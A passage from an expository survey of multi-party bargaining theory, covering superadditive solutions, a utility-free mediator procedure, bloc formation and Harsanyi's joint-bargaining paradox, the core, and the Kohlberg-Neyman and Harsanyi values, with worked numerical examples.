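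A superadditive solution prevents this. With all defaults at zero, it gives every party at least as much from the combined problem as from the separate solutions added together. Micha Perles and Michael Maschler found such a solution for two parties in 1981. In the construction that Kıbrıs describes, two points start at opposite ends of the Pareto optimal edge and move towards each other until they meet at the solution. At each stage, the change in A's utility multiplied by the change in B's is the same for both points.

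For example, suppose A and B must divide the same 2 units and a divisible good worth 4 to A and 1 to B. If they bargained over each separately, they would split both in half, giving A 3 and B 1.5. If they bargain over both together, the edge runs from (0, 3) to a corner at (4, 2) and then to (6, 0). Utilities change by 4 and 1 between the first end and the corner, and by 2 and 2 between the other end and the corner. Both products are 4, so the points meet at the corner. A gets the whole good and B gets both units, which leaves each better off than bargaining separately.

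With three parties, the Pareto optimal outcomes usually form a surface, which lacks the two endpoints where the two-party construction starts. No other construction can satisfy the same axioms, because Perles showed in *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982) that they contradict one another for three parties. Emilio Calvo and Esther Gutiérrez later extended the solution to larger groups, but any such extension must give up at least one of the axioms.

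Maximising a sum with fixed weights gives the same outcome, ties aside, whether the parties negotiate two matters together or separately, because the highest total for both matters is the sum of the highest totals for each. This holds for any number of parties. The result favours Armstrong's plan to set the weights once and maximise the same sum from then on. Normalising again for each matter would lose this advantage, because the weights would change.

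### A mediator who never sees utilities

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for a mediator who doesn't know the parties' utilities. It is meant for people or AI systems that know what they want but cannot put a number on it, or prefer to keep the number private.

The mediator asks each party for its favourite outcome and then makes a proposal. Each party says in which direction it would most like the proposal to move. For each party, the mediator draws an arrow in that direction, as long as the distance between the proposal and the party's favourite. The mediator then moves the proposal a small step in the direction of the arrows' sum and repeats the process. If parties cannot name a direction or a favourite, the mediator can estimate both by asking them to compare pairs of proposals.

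If all the arrows were equally long, two parties who wanted to move in opposite directions would cancel each other out wherever the mediator started, so the result would be arbitrary. With the lengths included, three towns at kilometres 0, 1 and 8 of a road would put a shared hospital at kilometre 3, the average of their favourite sites.

Gupta and colleagues proved that the procedure can stop only where, to a first approximation, no small change would benefit everyone. If each party's dissatisfaction is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough as the proposal moves away from that party's favourite, the procedure always converges to such a point. It treats the parties symmetrically, and applying an increasing function to a party's utility doesn't change the outcome. The outcome also satisfies contraction independence if there is only one possible stopping point.

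No procedure that relies only on preferred directions can always find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the proof's example, two parties choose a number x between 0 and 1. The first party's dissatisfaction is x² and the second's is (x − 1)². If each party's dissatisfaction at the default is 1, both solutions select 1/2. If the first party's dissatisfaction is x⁴ instead, it still wants to move towards 0 from every point, so the mediator receives the same answers, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.6.

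The new procedure selects 1/2 in both cases, although Shapley showed that no reasonable ordinal solution exists for two parties. His theorem applies to rules that use only the combinations of utilities, but the mediator also considers how far apart the outcomes are.

The procedure does not use the default, so a party may prefer no agreement to the result. If each town would rather keep its old clinic than have the hospital more than 4.5 kilometres away, all three would accept any site between kilometres 3.5 and 4.5, but the procedure still selects kilometre 3. Exaggerating how much one cares has no effect, but a party can change the result by lying about its favourite. The town at kilometre 8 could get the hospital built there by claiming to want it at kilometre 23.

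Relying on comparisons can also be slow. In simulations with ten investors choosing a shared portfolio, Gupta and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 comparisons per investor at each step, and larger portfolios required more comparisons to reach the same accuracy. So human parties would probably have to name their preferred directions themselves.

The parties no longer need a common scale for utility, but they still need one for the outcomes, because the result also depends on how those are measured. Suppose three drivers in a convoy want to travel at 20, 30 and 60 kilometres per hour. The average of these speeds is about 37. If the drivers describe the same choices as 3, 2 and 1 minutes per kilometre, the average is 2 minutes per kilometre, or 30 kilometres per hour.

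## Merging order, duplicate parties and blocs

The solutions described so far take the list of parties as given. But parties often meet in stages, and some may share a goal or agree to bargain as a bloc. The outcome can then depend on whether a group counts as one party or several.

### When two of three parties merge first

Armstrong wanted to know whether the order in which parties meet affects the result. An original example shows that it can. Three parties choose between options X, Y and Z, and each gets 0 if they do not agree. The last four columns give the sum of utilities when all three bargain at once and when two of them merge first.

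| Option | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | All at once | 1 and 3 first | 1 and 2 first | 2 and 3 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | **2.10** | 1.10 | **1.92** | **2.00** |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.70 | **1.15** | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Each party's best option is worth 1 to it, so all three utilities run from 0 to 1. If parties 1 and 3 merge first, their joint utility is 2 for X, 1.1 for Y and 0 for Z. The procedure halves this joint utility to give it a maximum of 1 before they bargain with party 2. The sum is then 1.15 for Y and 1.10 for X, so Y is selected. The other two merging orders select X, as does bargaining all at once.

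The order matters because a merged pair counts as one party, and its members lose more weight the more they agree. When parties 1 and 3 merge, rescaling halves their weights, while party 2 keeps its full weight. Parties 1 and 2 would lose less by merging because they disagree about the best option. Their joint utility never exceeds 1.2, so rescaling would divide their weights by 1.2. If two parties had exactly opposed interests, their joint utility would never exceed 1 and they would lose nothing.

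The Nash solution also depends on the order. If all three bargain at once, it selects a lottery with about a 40 per cent chance of X and about a 60 per cent chance of Y. If parties 1 and 3 bargain as one party whose utility is the sum of theirs, it selects Y for certain.

Under mutual worth, merging can increase a pair's weight instead. Suppose again that A owns 34 units of a resource, B and C own 33 each, and everyone has linear utility. If all three bargain at once, A gets all 100 units. If B and C merge first, they own 66 units, and control of A would give them only 34 more, while control of the pair would give A 66 more. The pair's combined range is small because B and C no longer need anything from each other. A unit held by B or C now counts almost twice as much as a unit held by A, so A loses everything. If A merges with either B or C first, A gets everything.

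The order Armstrong asked about can therefore matter a great deal, even on his own scale. B and C have a strong reason to meet before either meets A.

### Weights that survive a merger

The merging order doesn't matter if every party keeps a fixed weight in each merger and nobody rescales the joint utility. In the first example, the joint utility of parties 1 and 3 would keep its maximum of 2. Adding party 2's utility would then give the same totals as bargaining all at once, because a sum does not depend on how its terms are grouped.

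Rescaling each group's maximum utility to its number of members doesn't stop merging from changing the outcome. Suppose three options give parties 1, 2 and 3 utilities of (1, 0.1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.2, 1). The third option has the highest sum, 1.2. If parties 1 and 2 merge first, their joint utility has a maximum of 1.1, and rescaling it to 2 nearly doubles their weights. The first option then beats the third by 2 to 1.36. Parties that disagree gain weight this way because their joint maximum is lower and is scaled up more.

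Fixed weights also require a decision about who counts as a party. If weights add up, the weight of the galactic republic in *Gains from trade* is the sum of its citizens' weights. Starting from families or planets instead would give the republic a different weight relative to the slug in each case. The weights must also stay the same when new parties arrive, which rules out mutual worth with full control.

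The first merger may also change the default for the next negotiation. Suppose that once parties 1 and 3 have merged, they can reach a joint utility of 0.4 without party 2. Their range shrinks from 2 to 1.6, which raises each member's weight from 0.50 to 0.63, and X wins again by 1.35 to 1.29. X wins whenever the joint default is above 0.2.

A merger that harms party 2 can have the same effect. If party 2's default falls from 0 to −0.2, its range grows to 1.2 and its weight drops to 0.83. X then has a higher weighted sum than Y even if the merged pair can achieve nothing alone. With fixed weights, neither change would affect the choice.

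### Two parties with the same goal

Parties 1 and 3 in the first example want nearly the same thing. How to count such parties is easier to study when they want exactly the same thing.

Suppose three parties divide a resource between two goals. Parties 1 and 2 care only about goal A, party 3 cares only about goal B, and all three have linear utility. If goal A receives a share a, the utilities are (a, a, 1 − a). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes them equal, so a is 1/2. The Nash solution maximises their product, a²(1 − a), so a is 2/3. The sum of the utilities is 1 + a, so maximising it gives goal A the whole resource.

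If parties 1 and 2 count as one, the utilities are (a, 1 − a). The first two solutions then divide the resource equally, and every division gives the same sum of utilities.

| Solution | Share of goal A, two supporters | Share of goal A, supporters counted as one |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nash | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Highest sum | Everything | Any share (tie) |

The sum gives an extreme result because the utilities are linear. If each party's utility is the square root of its goal's share, maximising the sum gives goal A 4/5 when its supporters count separately and 1/2 when they count as one. The other two solutions give the same shares as they do with linear utilities.

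Treutlein considers the Kalai-Smorodinsky result a mistake. In his example, each of three parties starts with 1 unit of utility to provide, and the first two have the same utility function. Those two benefit from each other's efforts, so the default is (2, 2, 1). Cooperation produces a surplus of 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (2.5, 2.5, 1.5), so only half of the surplus goes to the goal two parties share. Treutlein points out that if those two had different goals, they would get a third each, or 2/3 in total. The Nash solution gives their shared goal 2/3 of the surplus, and the outcome is about (2.67, 2.67, 1.33).

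The objection is weaker than it looks. With three different goals, each party would get 1/3 of the surplus under either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When two of the goals coincide, every unit spent on the shared goal benefits two parties. The Nash solution gives this whole advantage to the pair, who now gain 2/3 each, while the third party stays at 1/3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises everyone's gain to 1/2. Treutlein compares how much of the resource each goal receives, but someone who cares about how well each party does could reasonably prefer the equal result. Maximising the sum is harder to defend, since the third party gets none of the surplus merely because the other two agree.

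Mutual worth gives duplicates more than proportional influence. Suppose three parties each own one unit of the resource, and parties 1 and 2 both support goal A. Party 1 gains nothing from controlling party 2's unit, which already goes to goal A, so parties 1 and 2 each have a range of 1, while party 3 has a range of 2. The weights are 1, 1 and 1/2, so the supporters of goal A outweigh party 3 by 4 to 1. If they counted as one party with two units, the ratio would be 2 to 1. Nine duplicates counted separately outweigh a single opponent by 81 to 1, the same ratio as on the random dictator scale.

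### Splitting one party into several

Under the Nash solution, duplicates have the same effect as extra bargaining power. Kalai (1977) showed in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* that the solutions satisfying all of Nash's axioms except symmetry are precisely those one gets by replicating the parties and applying the ordinary Nash solution.

Suppose three copies of one party, each with gain u, bargain with two copies of another, each with gain v. The Nash product is then u³v², and maximising it gives a weighted Nash solution in which the first party has 3/5 of the bargaining power. If the parties are dividing a resource between two goals and have linear utility, the first party's goal gets 3/5 of it.

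The equivalence gives bargaining power a concrete meaning, but it also means that a party can often do better under the Nash solution by splitting its interests between two agents who pretend to be independent. According to *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986), Kalai regarded this as a drawback of the Nash solution and showed that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution avoids it.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has that protection when both agents must enjoy the same utility, as the two supporters of goal A do. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* argues that this requirement is too restrictive outside a state-controlled economy, and that a party should be free to divide its gains among its agents in any way. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is then vulnerable too. For example, two parties with linear utility would split one unit equally. If one of them sends two agents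 who claim separate shares, each of the three negotiators could at best get the whole unit, so each receives 1/3 and the party with two agents collects 2/3.

A party gains nothing by splitting into copies if the copies must share a fixed weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as the parties and use each theory's probability as its exponent in the Nash product. Dividing a theory with a probability of 0.6 into two identical versions with 0.3 each leaves the product unchanged, because u to the power 0.3, multiplied by itself, is u to the power 0.6.

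Greaves and Cotton-Barratt contrast this with the rule of following the most probable theory. Under that rule, splitting the theory would let a rival with a probability of 0.4 win.

The same method works for a weighted sum. A weight of 0.6 on one utility function is equivalent to weights of 0.3 on each of two identical copies. The probabilities of theories have to add up to 1, so a second version of a theory must take its probability from the first, whereas a second person with the same goal usually has a claim of their own. But that person is mathematically identical to an agent whom someone else has sent to claim an extra share.

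### The joint-bargaining paradox

Parties can also lose by merging when they have no goal in common. Suppose three parties with linear utility divide one unit, and each cares only about its own share. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give each party 1/3. If parties 1 and 2 form a bloc that bargains as one, there are only two sides, and each gets 1/2. Parties 1 and 2 then have 1/4 each, less than before the merger, while party 3 gains.

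John Harsanyi described this joint-bargaining paradox in 1977. If k of n parties form a bloc, there are n − k + 1 sides, so each member gets 1/(k(n − k + 1)) instead of 1/n. Members lose whenever the bloc contains more than one party but not all of them. If five of ten parties merge, each member's share falls from 1/10 to 1/30.

The cause is the same as in the example with X, Y and Z. Maximising a sum can produce the same loss. If each party's utility is the square root of its share, the sum is highest when each party gets 1/3. If parties 1 and 2 merge and rescale their joint utility to a maximum of 1, they get only 1/2 between them. If they keep their original weights, they still get 2/3.

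*Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, by Chae and Heidhues, extends the Nash solution to negotiations between blocs, treating each bloc as an institution whose preferences combine those of its members. In their model, forming a bloc is unprofitable in pure bargaining, where nobody can gain anything unless everyone agrees, but it can be profitable in other cases.

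The result does not depend on one particular way of generalising the Nash solution. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) proved that several rules for games in which the parties belong to groups all give this same solution when applied to bargaining problems.

The paradox seems to conflict with the common belief that people gain strength by joining together. Imai notes in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* that the situations people have in mind are usually not pure bargaining. A union, for instance, can threaten a strike that its members could not carry out separately.

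### Keeping the right to talk

Chae and Heidhues argue that the loss arises because a bloc replaces its members' separate "rights to talk" with a single one, which benefits outsiders. Vidal-Puga's *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (2005) makes this idea precise by treating the right to talk as the chance to make a proposal.

In Vidal-Puga's model, a randomly chosen member of each bloc first proposes an agreement to the other members. If every bloc accepts its own member's proposal, one of these proposals, chosen at random, goes to the other blocs. A rejection can lead to another round or force the proposer, or its whole bloc, to leave. An earlier version gave every bloc the same chance of having its proposal chosen. Vidal-Puga instead makes this chance proportional to the bloc's size, so that members keep their rights to talk.

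When three parties divide one unit, his formula gives each of them 1/3 whether or not two of them form a bloc. He also applies the formula to an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis, in which the parties can achieve something without a full agreement, but private information limits what parties 1 and 2 can do together. If every bloc has an equal chance to propose, forming a bloc lowers the payoff of parties 1 and 2 from about 1.135 to 1.125 each. If a bloc's chance depends on its size, forming one raises their payoff to about 1.167 each.

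In the published version, Vidal-Puga (2012) showed that the paradox disappears for all convex games. In a convex game, a party adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. Dividing one unit by unanimous agreement is an example, since nobody adds anything until the group is complete.

Counting members lets a party gain by recruiting someone with nothing to offer. Suppose parties 1 and 2 can produce one unit together and would split it equally, while party 3 can contribute nothing. If parties 2 and 3 form a bloc, the 2005 formula gives 1/3 to party 1, 7/12 to party 2 and 1/12 to party 3. Party 3 adds only an extra chance to propose. Vidal-Puga defends this kind of result by arguing that such parties, if they have bargaining power of their own, can strengthen whichever bloc they join. But party 2 could get the same result by inventing party 3, so using the rule again requires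 someone to decide who counts as a party.

If blocs do not keep their rights to talk, their members have a reason to leave. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, model a bloc whose members can each choose to stay or to bargain alone. If four parties divide one unit and three of them start as a bloc, each member gets 1/6. A member who leaves gets 1/3, while the two who remain still get 1/6 each. If one of those two also leaves, all four parties are independent and get 1/4 each.

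The first to leave therefore gains most, but only until the others follow. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga proved that members who switch one at a time, whenever switching benefits them, always reach an arrangement that nobody wants to change. This result depends on how their model divides the gains between and within blocs, and other ways of dividing them can lead to endless switching.

### Blocs that need not act as one

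Imai questions the assumption that a bloc must bargain through a single representative. If its members can sign any binding contract, they can sign one that lets each keep bargaining individually and only redistributes what they receive. They would therefore not act through one representative if it left them worse off. Imai and Watanabe had earlier shown that when utilities are linear and blocs can use such contracts, forming a bloc does not change how the parties divide the gains.

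A bloc can do better still if some of its members dislike risk. In Imai's example, three parties divide one unit of money. Party 1 has linear utility, while parties 2 and 3 each have utility equal to the square root of what they receive. The Nash solution gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If parties 2 and 3 split their income equally and send one representative with the same attitude to risk, they get only 1/3 between them.

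They can instead agree that if the bloc receives y, party 3 will get ky², for some constant k, and party 2 will get the rest. Party 3's utility is then √k × y, which is linear in the bloc's income, so party 3 bargains as if it were indifferent to risk. Party 2 accepts every offer that party 3 accepts. When the parties are very patient, the bloc gets 2/3 of the money, the same share that two parties with linear utility would get between them when bargaining with a third.

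The bloc gains because the contract turns one member into a tougher negotiator, not because the members insure each other against losses. Whether both members gain depends on k. Imai suggests k = 1/4 and states that both gain, but party 3 would then receive 1/9, less than the 1/4 it gets without a bloc. If k is 0.6, party 3 receives about 0.27 and party 2 receives 0.40, so both are better off.

Competition for partners can remove even this benefit for some members. When any party may propose a bloc, the invited party accepts 1/5 in Imai's equilibrium, although it would get 1/4 if blocs were impossible. It accepts because it expects nothing better if it refuses.

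A merger can also strengthen its members when they face different opponents. Chae and Heidhues show this in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* for two independent markets, each with one buyer and one seller. Their main example is cable operators who negotiate with broadcasters in separate local markets.

An original calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each operator bargains with its own broadcaster over one unit of money. An operator's utility is the square root of its income, while the broadcasters have linear utility. Under the Nash solution, each operator gets 1/3. If the operators merge and share their income equally, they still have the income from one deal if the other falls through, so they can bargain harder. Each deal then gives them about 0.46. The operators do not lose a right to talk by merging, because both negotiations still have two sides.

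## Coalitions that can act without the rest

In pure bargaining, a bloc's members can achieve nothing until everyone agrees, but in many real groups some members can act without the rest. Two of three firms can merge, for example, and two of three governments can sign a treaty. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions don't account for these possibilities, because they use only the default point and the outcomes that the whole group can reach. Maximising a normalised sum also leaves them out, since it selects an outcome without testing whether two parties would do better by themselves. This omission does no harm when there are only two parties, because anyone who walks away is alone, and the default point already describes that case.

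### When any two can leave the third

Suppose three parties can pay each other, and each party's utility is the money it ends up with. A party alone gets nothing, any two can secure 1 between them, and all three together can get t.

If t is 1.2, an equal split gives each party 0.4. Any two parties then have 0.8 together but could get 1 by leaving. Unequal splits are unstable too. If parties 1 and 2 take 0.5 each and leave 0.2 for party 3, party 3 can offer party 1 a separate deal in which party 1 gets 0.6 and party 3 gets 0.4. Party 2 would then have nothing, so it could make one of them a better offer, and the bidding can continue indefinitely.

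The core contains the outcomes that withstand all such offers. An outcome is in the core if no coalition (any subgroup of the parties) can make all its members better off by acting alone. In this example, the amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃ must satisfy

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1

Each amount appears twice, so adding the three conditions gives 2t ≥ 3. If t is below 3/2, the core is empty. At exactly 3/2 it contains only the equal split, and above 3/2 it also contains unequal ones. When t is 1.8, for example, a party can get anything from 0.2 to 0.8 in the core. The core limits what the parties can agree on, but it usually leaves more than one possible agreement to bargain over.

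The same argument works for larger groups. If any k of n parties can secure 1, the core is empty unless the whole group can get at least n/k. A group of ten in which any six can secure 1 needs a total of about 1.67. When the core is empty, the parties may still reach a deal, but some coalition could always do better by itself. Something else then has to keep the parties from leaving, such as a binding contract or the time and expense of starting again.

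A solution can also fall outside the core when the core is not empty. Suppose t is again 1.2, and parties 1 and 2 are the only pair that can secure a total of 1 together. Party 3 then gets at most 0.2 in the core. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still give everyone 0.4, so parties 1 and 2 would get only 0.8 together and would leave. Maximising a weighted sum with a slightly higher weight for party 3 would give that party the whole 1.2.

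One could repair this case by moving the default to (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is what the parties would get if 1 and 2 left and shared equally. The Nash solution would then be about (0.57, 0.57, 0.07), which is in the core. But if every pair can secure 1, each party can point to a deal that would give it 0.5. These claims total 1.5, more than the 1.2 available, so they cannot serve as a default.

### Unstable agreements without payments

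Treutlein studies stability for parties who cannot pay each other. He assumes that utilities are additively separable. In one of his examples, the decisions add the following amounts to the utilities of parties 1, 2 and 3:

| Decision-maker | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | (3, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Party 2 | (0, 3, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
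| Party 3 | (0, 0, 3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

He considers two defaults. One is the Nash equilibrium, where each party does what is best for itself. The other is the threat point, where each party chooses its default behaviour to improve its bargaining position. In this example, each party takes its first option under both defaults, which gives (3, 3, 3).

The Nash solution is about (4.33, 4.33, 5.67). Parties 1 and 2 could instead both take their second option and get 5 each, whatever party 3 did. Including party 3 makes them worse off because they can help it while giving up little utility, and it can do little for them. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same problem, with utilities of about (4.41, 4.41, 5.35). No coalition can improve on (5, 5, 3) for all its members, so the core is not empty, but neither solution is in it.

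Whether the core is empty in general depends on how a departing coalition expects outsiders to respond. If it expects the worst, leaving is less attractive and more agreements are stable. The usual definition assumes the worst possible response, even if outsiders would have to harm themselves to hurt the coalition. To exclude such threats, Treutlein proposes an alternative in which outsiders can form their own coalitions, each adopting any plan that is Pareto optimal for its members. For each outsider and each member of the departing coalition, it then assumes the plan under which the outsider contributes least to that member.

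He proved that if utilities are additively separable, the core under this assumption about threats always contains at least one outcome. The proof relies on a 1967 theorem by Herbert Scarf. The core with unrestricted threats is at least as large, so it is not empty either.

### Harm to the party left out

The result fails if the outsiders respond with their Nash equilibrium decisions, as though nobody else had started to cooperate. Treutlein's counterexample uses these contributions:

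| Decision-maker | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | (5, 0, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Party 2 | (0, 5, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Party 3 | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

In equilibrium everyone takes the first option, and the utilities are (5, 5, 15). Party 3 does well because the separate projects of parties 1 and 2 happen to benefit party 3. But parties 1 and 2 also share a goal. If both pursue it by taking the second option, they get 8 each and party 3 drops to 5.

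Everyone could do better than the equilibrium. If parties 1 and 2 both take the third option, the utilities are (6, 6, 17). However, these two can get 8 each by acting together, so they will reject any outcome that gives both of them less than 8. Without an agreement, party 3 expects 15 and parties 1 and 2 expect 5 each. If party 3 gets at least 15 and one of the pair gets at least 5, the other can get at most about 7.1, so the core is empty.

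Payments would not solve the problem. The pair can claim 16 and party 3 claims 15, for a total of 31, but the highest achievable total is 29. The claims conflict because party 3 bases its claim on the assumption that the other two will not cooperate. Under Treutlein's more pessimistic assumption, party 3 expects only 5 by itself, and (8, 8, 5) is in the core. This assumption seems more realistic here, because parties 1 and 2 have good reason to cooperate if the talks with party 3 fail.

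To get a stable solution, Treutlein suggests using each party's best result under that assumption as the default. At least one outcome in the core then gives everyone at least the default, but the Nash solution from this default need not be in the core. In his first example the new default is again (3, 3, 3), so the Nash solution doesn't change and parties 1 and 2 would still leave. A default that is already in the core would guarantee a stable Nash solution, as he points out, but someone would first have to choose that default.

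### Measuring each coalition against the rest

A bargaining solution can use each coalition's strength to determine what its members get, instead of checking the agreement for stability afterwards. This is simplest when the parties can pay each other.

Diffractor starts from the CoCo value. For two parties, this depends on s, the highest total they can produce, and δ, the value of the zero-sum game in which party 1 tries to maximise its money minus party 2's and party 2 tries to minimise that difference. Party 1 gets (s + δ)/2 and party 2 gets (s − δ)/2.

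Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give an example in which party 1 chooses a row and party 2 chooses a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (1, 5) | (2, 4) |
| Bottom | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The highest total is 6. Party 1 can bring the difference to 0 by choosing the bottom row, so δ is 0 and each party gets 3. They play the top row, and party 2 pays party 1 not to choose the bottom one. If party 1 lost one unit in the bottom left outcome, δ would be −1 and the parties would get 2.5 and 3.5, so the threat would still work, but less well.

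The parties' anti-agent points are 1 and 0 in both versions, because an anti-agent in party 1's place would choose the bottom row however much party 1 lost by it. Dividing the gains equally from those points would give 3.5 and 2.5 in both. The CoCo value differs between the versions because each side in the conflict counts its own losses as well as the damage it does.

Kohlberg and Neyman extend the idea to any number of parties, building on earlier work by Nash, Shapley and Harsanyi. For every coalition S, they consider a zero-sum game against everyone else. Each side coordinates fully, and the payoff to S is its members' total money minus the outsiders' total. The value of this game, δ(S), is the coalition's threat power. For the whole group, δ is simply the highest total. With three parties, party 1 gets

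⅓ × [δ(1) + ½(δ(1, 2) + δ(1, 3)) + δ(1, 2, 3)]

In general, one averages the threat power of all coalitions of each size that include the party, and then averages over the sizes.

In the earlier case, only parties 1 and 2 can secure 1 as a pair, and t is 1.2. Together they have a threat power of 1, so party 3 alone has −1. Every other coalition except the whole group has 0, including party 1 or party 2 alone. Parties 1 and 2 therefore each get ⅓ × (0 + ½ + 1.2), or about 0.57, and party 3 gets ⅓ × (−1 + 0 + 1.2), or about 0.07. This is the repaired Nash outcome from before, reached without anyone having to choose a new default. If every pair could secure 1, the formula would give each party 0.4.

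Even a party with no decisions to make can affect the result. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, parties 1 and 2 each choose one of two options. All three parties get 2 if both choose the first, 1 if both choose the second, and 0 if the choices differ. The threat powers for party 1 are as follows:

| Coalition | Outsiders | Difference if choices match | Threat power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | −2 or −1 | −2/3 |
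| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 or 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 or 1 | 2/3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | nobody | 6 or 3 | 6 |

Parties 1 and 2 get about 2.22 each and party 3 gets about 1.56. All three choose the first option, and party 3 then transfers about 0.22 to each of the others because they could have deprived it of its 2. Without party 3, parties 1 and 2 would get 2 each.

Five axioms determine the formula. The parties must divide the highest total, and interchangeable parties must get the same amount. A party gets nothing if it has no effect on anyone and nothing at stake. When the parties play two unrelated games, the values must add up. If every coalition, including the whole group, has a threat power of zero, everyone must get zero. Kohlberg and Neyman proved that the formula never gives a party less than it can guarantee by itself.

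### From one anti-agent to many conflicts

Armstrong's anti-agent construction requires one conflict per party, in which a single opponent controls everyone else. The Kohlberg-Neyman value uses one conflict for every way to divide the group into two sides. With three parties there are still three conflicts, each between one party and the other two, but with ten parties there are 511. The value also assumes that the members of each side can coordinate as if a single agent controlled them.

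The opponents are less extreme than anti-agents, since they also care about their own money. The conflicts also determine the parties' shares directly instead of setting the low end of a scale, which prevents the earlier section's odd result, where a bystander benefited from someone else's weapon. Suppose party 2 can destroy 4 units of party 1's money at no cost, and the three parties have nothing else to bargain over. Party 1's threat power is −4 alone, −4 with party 3 and 0 with party 2. Under the formula, party 1 loses 2, party 2 gains 2 and party 3 gets nothing. If the attack cost party 2 one unit, its gain would fall to 1.5, and if it cost 4, the threat would be worthless.

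The solution still rewards threats, which is why Diffractor looked beyond the CoCo value. Kohlberg and Neyman see this as useful for measuring what power is worth, for example to an official who might take bribes. If the official can approve or reject each of many equally profitable projects separately, the value gives the official half the total profit. A coalition that includes the official can approve its members' projects and reject everyone else's, so a coalition of any size benefits from the official's support.

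If the official can only approve all the projects or none, the share falls to about a quarter. A coalition that includes the official but owns fewer than half of the projects would help its opponents more than itself by approving them. Its best threat is therefore to reject them all, which gives it a threat power of zero.

The approval rule matters even more when there are two officials. If both must approve the projects, together they get about 42 per cent of the profit. If approval from either is enough, they get only about 8 per cent, because a coalition with only one of them can no longer block the projects.

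Taking coalitions into account in this way does not guarantee that they will accept the result. Suppose party 1 owns an item that is worth nothing to party 1 but 1 to each of parties 2 and 3. The Kohlberg-Neyman value gives party 1 2/3 and each buyer 1/6. Party 1 and either buyer together get 5/6, but they could get 1 by trading without the other buyer. The only outcome in the core gives party 1 everything, because the buyers compete for the item.

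### Weights that depend on the outcome

When the parties cannot pay each other, the utilities of a coalition's members cannot be added until someone chooses weights for them. Harsanyi in 1963 and Shapley in 1969 both proposed that the weights and the outcome should determine each other. One starts with trial weights, calculates the outcome they imply, checks whether the same weights justify that outcome, and tries different weights if they do not.

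Shapley's method treats weighted utility as though it were money. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, sets out the conditions, which amount to the following steps:

1. Choose a weight for each party.
2. For each coalition, find the highest weighted sum of utilities that its members can reach.
3. Put the parties in every possible order and calculate how much each adds to the sum of those before it. The average of these amounts is the party's Shapley value.
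4. Divide each party's Shapley value by its weight to get its utility.

If the whole group can reach these utilities, they are a solution. Otherwise the weights are wrong, because the result depends on transfers of utility that nobody can make.

Harsanyi's method does not assume that small coalitions can make such payments. Each coalition promises each of its members a dividend, and these dividends must be equal after each is multiplied by the member's weight. A party's utility in a coalition is the sum of its dividends from that coalition and from every smaller coalition within it that includes the party. The resulting utilities must lie on the edge of the coalition's feasible set, so a dividend is negative if the smaller coalitions have already promised too much. As Hart explains, any set of positive weights leads to exactly one outcome under standard assumptions. The weights are the right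 ones if that outcome also has the highest weighted sum of utilities.

In pure bargaining, with defaults at zero, both methods give the Nash solution. No smaller coalition has anything to distribute, so everyone's weighted gain must be the same. Each party's weight is therefore inversely proportional to its gain. Only the Nash outcome maximises the weighted sum of gains when the weights are set this way.

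When the parties can pay each other, Harsanyi's original method gives the Kohlberg-Neyman value. The method lets each coalition choose a threat strategy to increase its own weighted total relative to the outsiders' total. Hart's version skips this step and takes what each coalition can achieve as given.

Harsanyi proved that at least one solution exists if the feasible set is closed and bounded, is not flat in any direction, and has an edge without corners. The solution is unique if there are only two parties, if the problem is one of pure bargaining, or if the parties can pay each other. He stated that other problems can have several solutions.

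Hart finds that the axioms for the two methods are essentially the same. The axioms for Shapley's solution concern only the utilities that the parties finally get, while those for Harsanyi's also concern what every smaller coalition would give its members. In both cases the axioms single out one method, but the theorem covers only problems that have a solution, and a problem may have more than one.

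### A pair with no need of the third party

Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, argued that both methods can give highly counter-intuitive results that seem inconsistent with rational play. The difficulty appears in a three-party problem with these options:

| Coalition | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

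A party alone gets nothing, and all three together can only choose a lottery over the same three options. Parties 1 and 2 both like the first option best and can carry it out without party 3. That option is the only outcome in the core, and party 3 can offer nothing that would make either of them prefer another.

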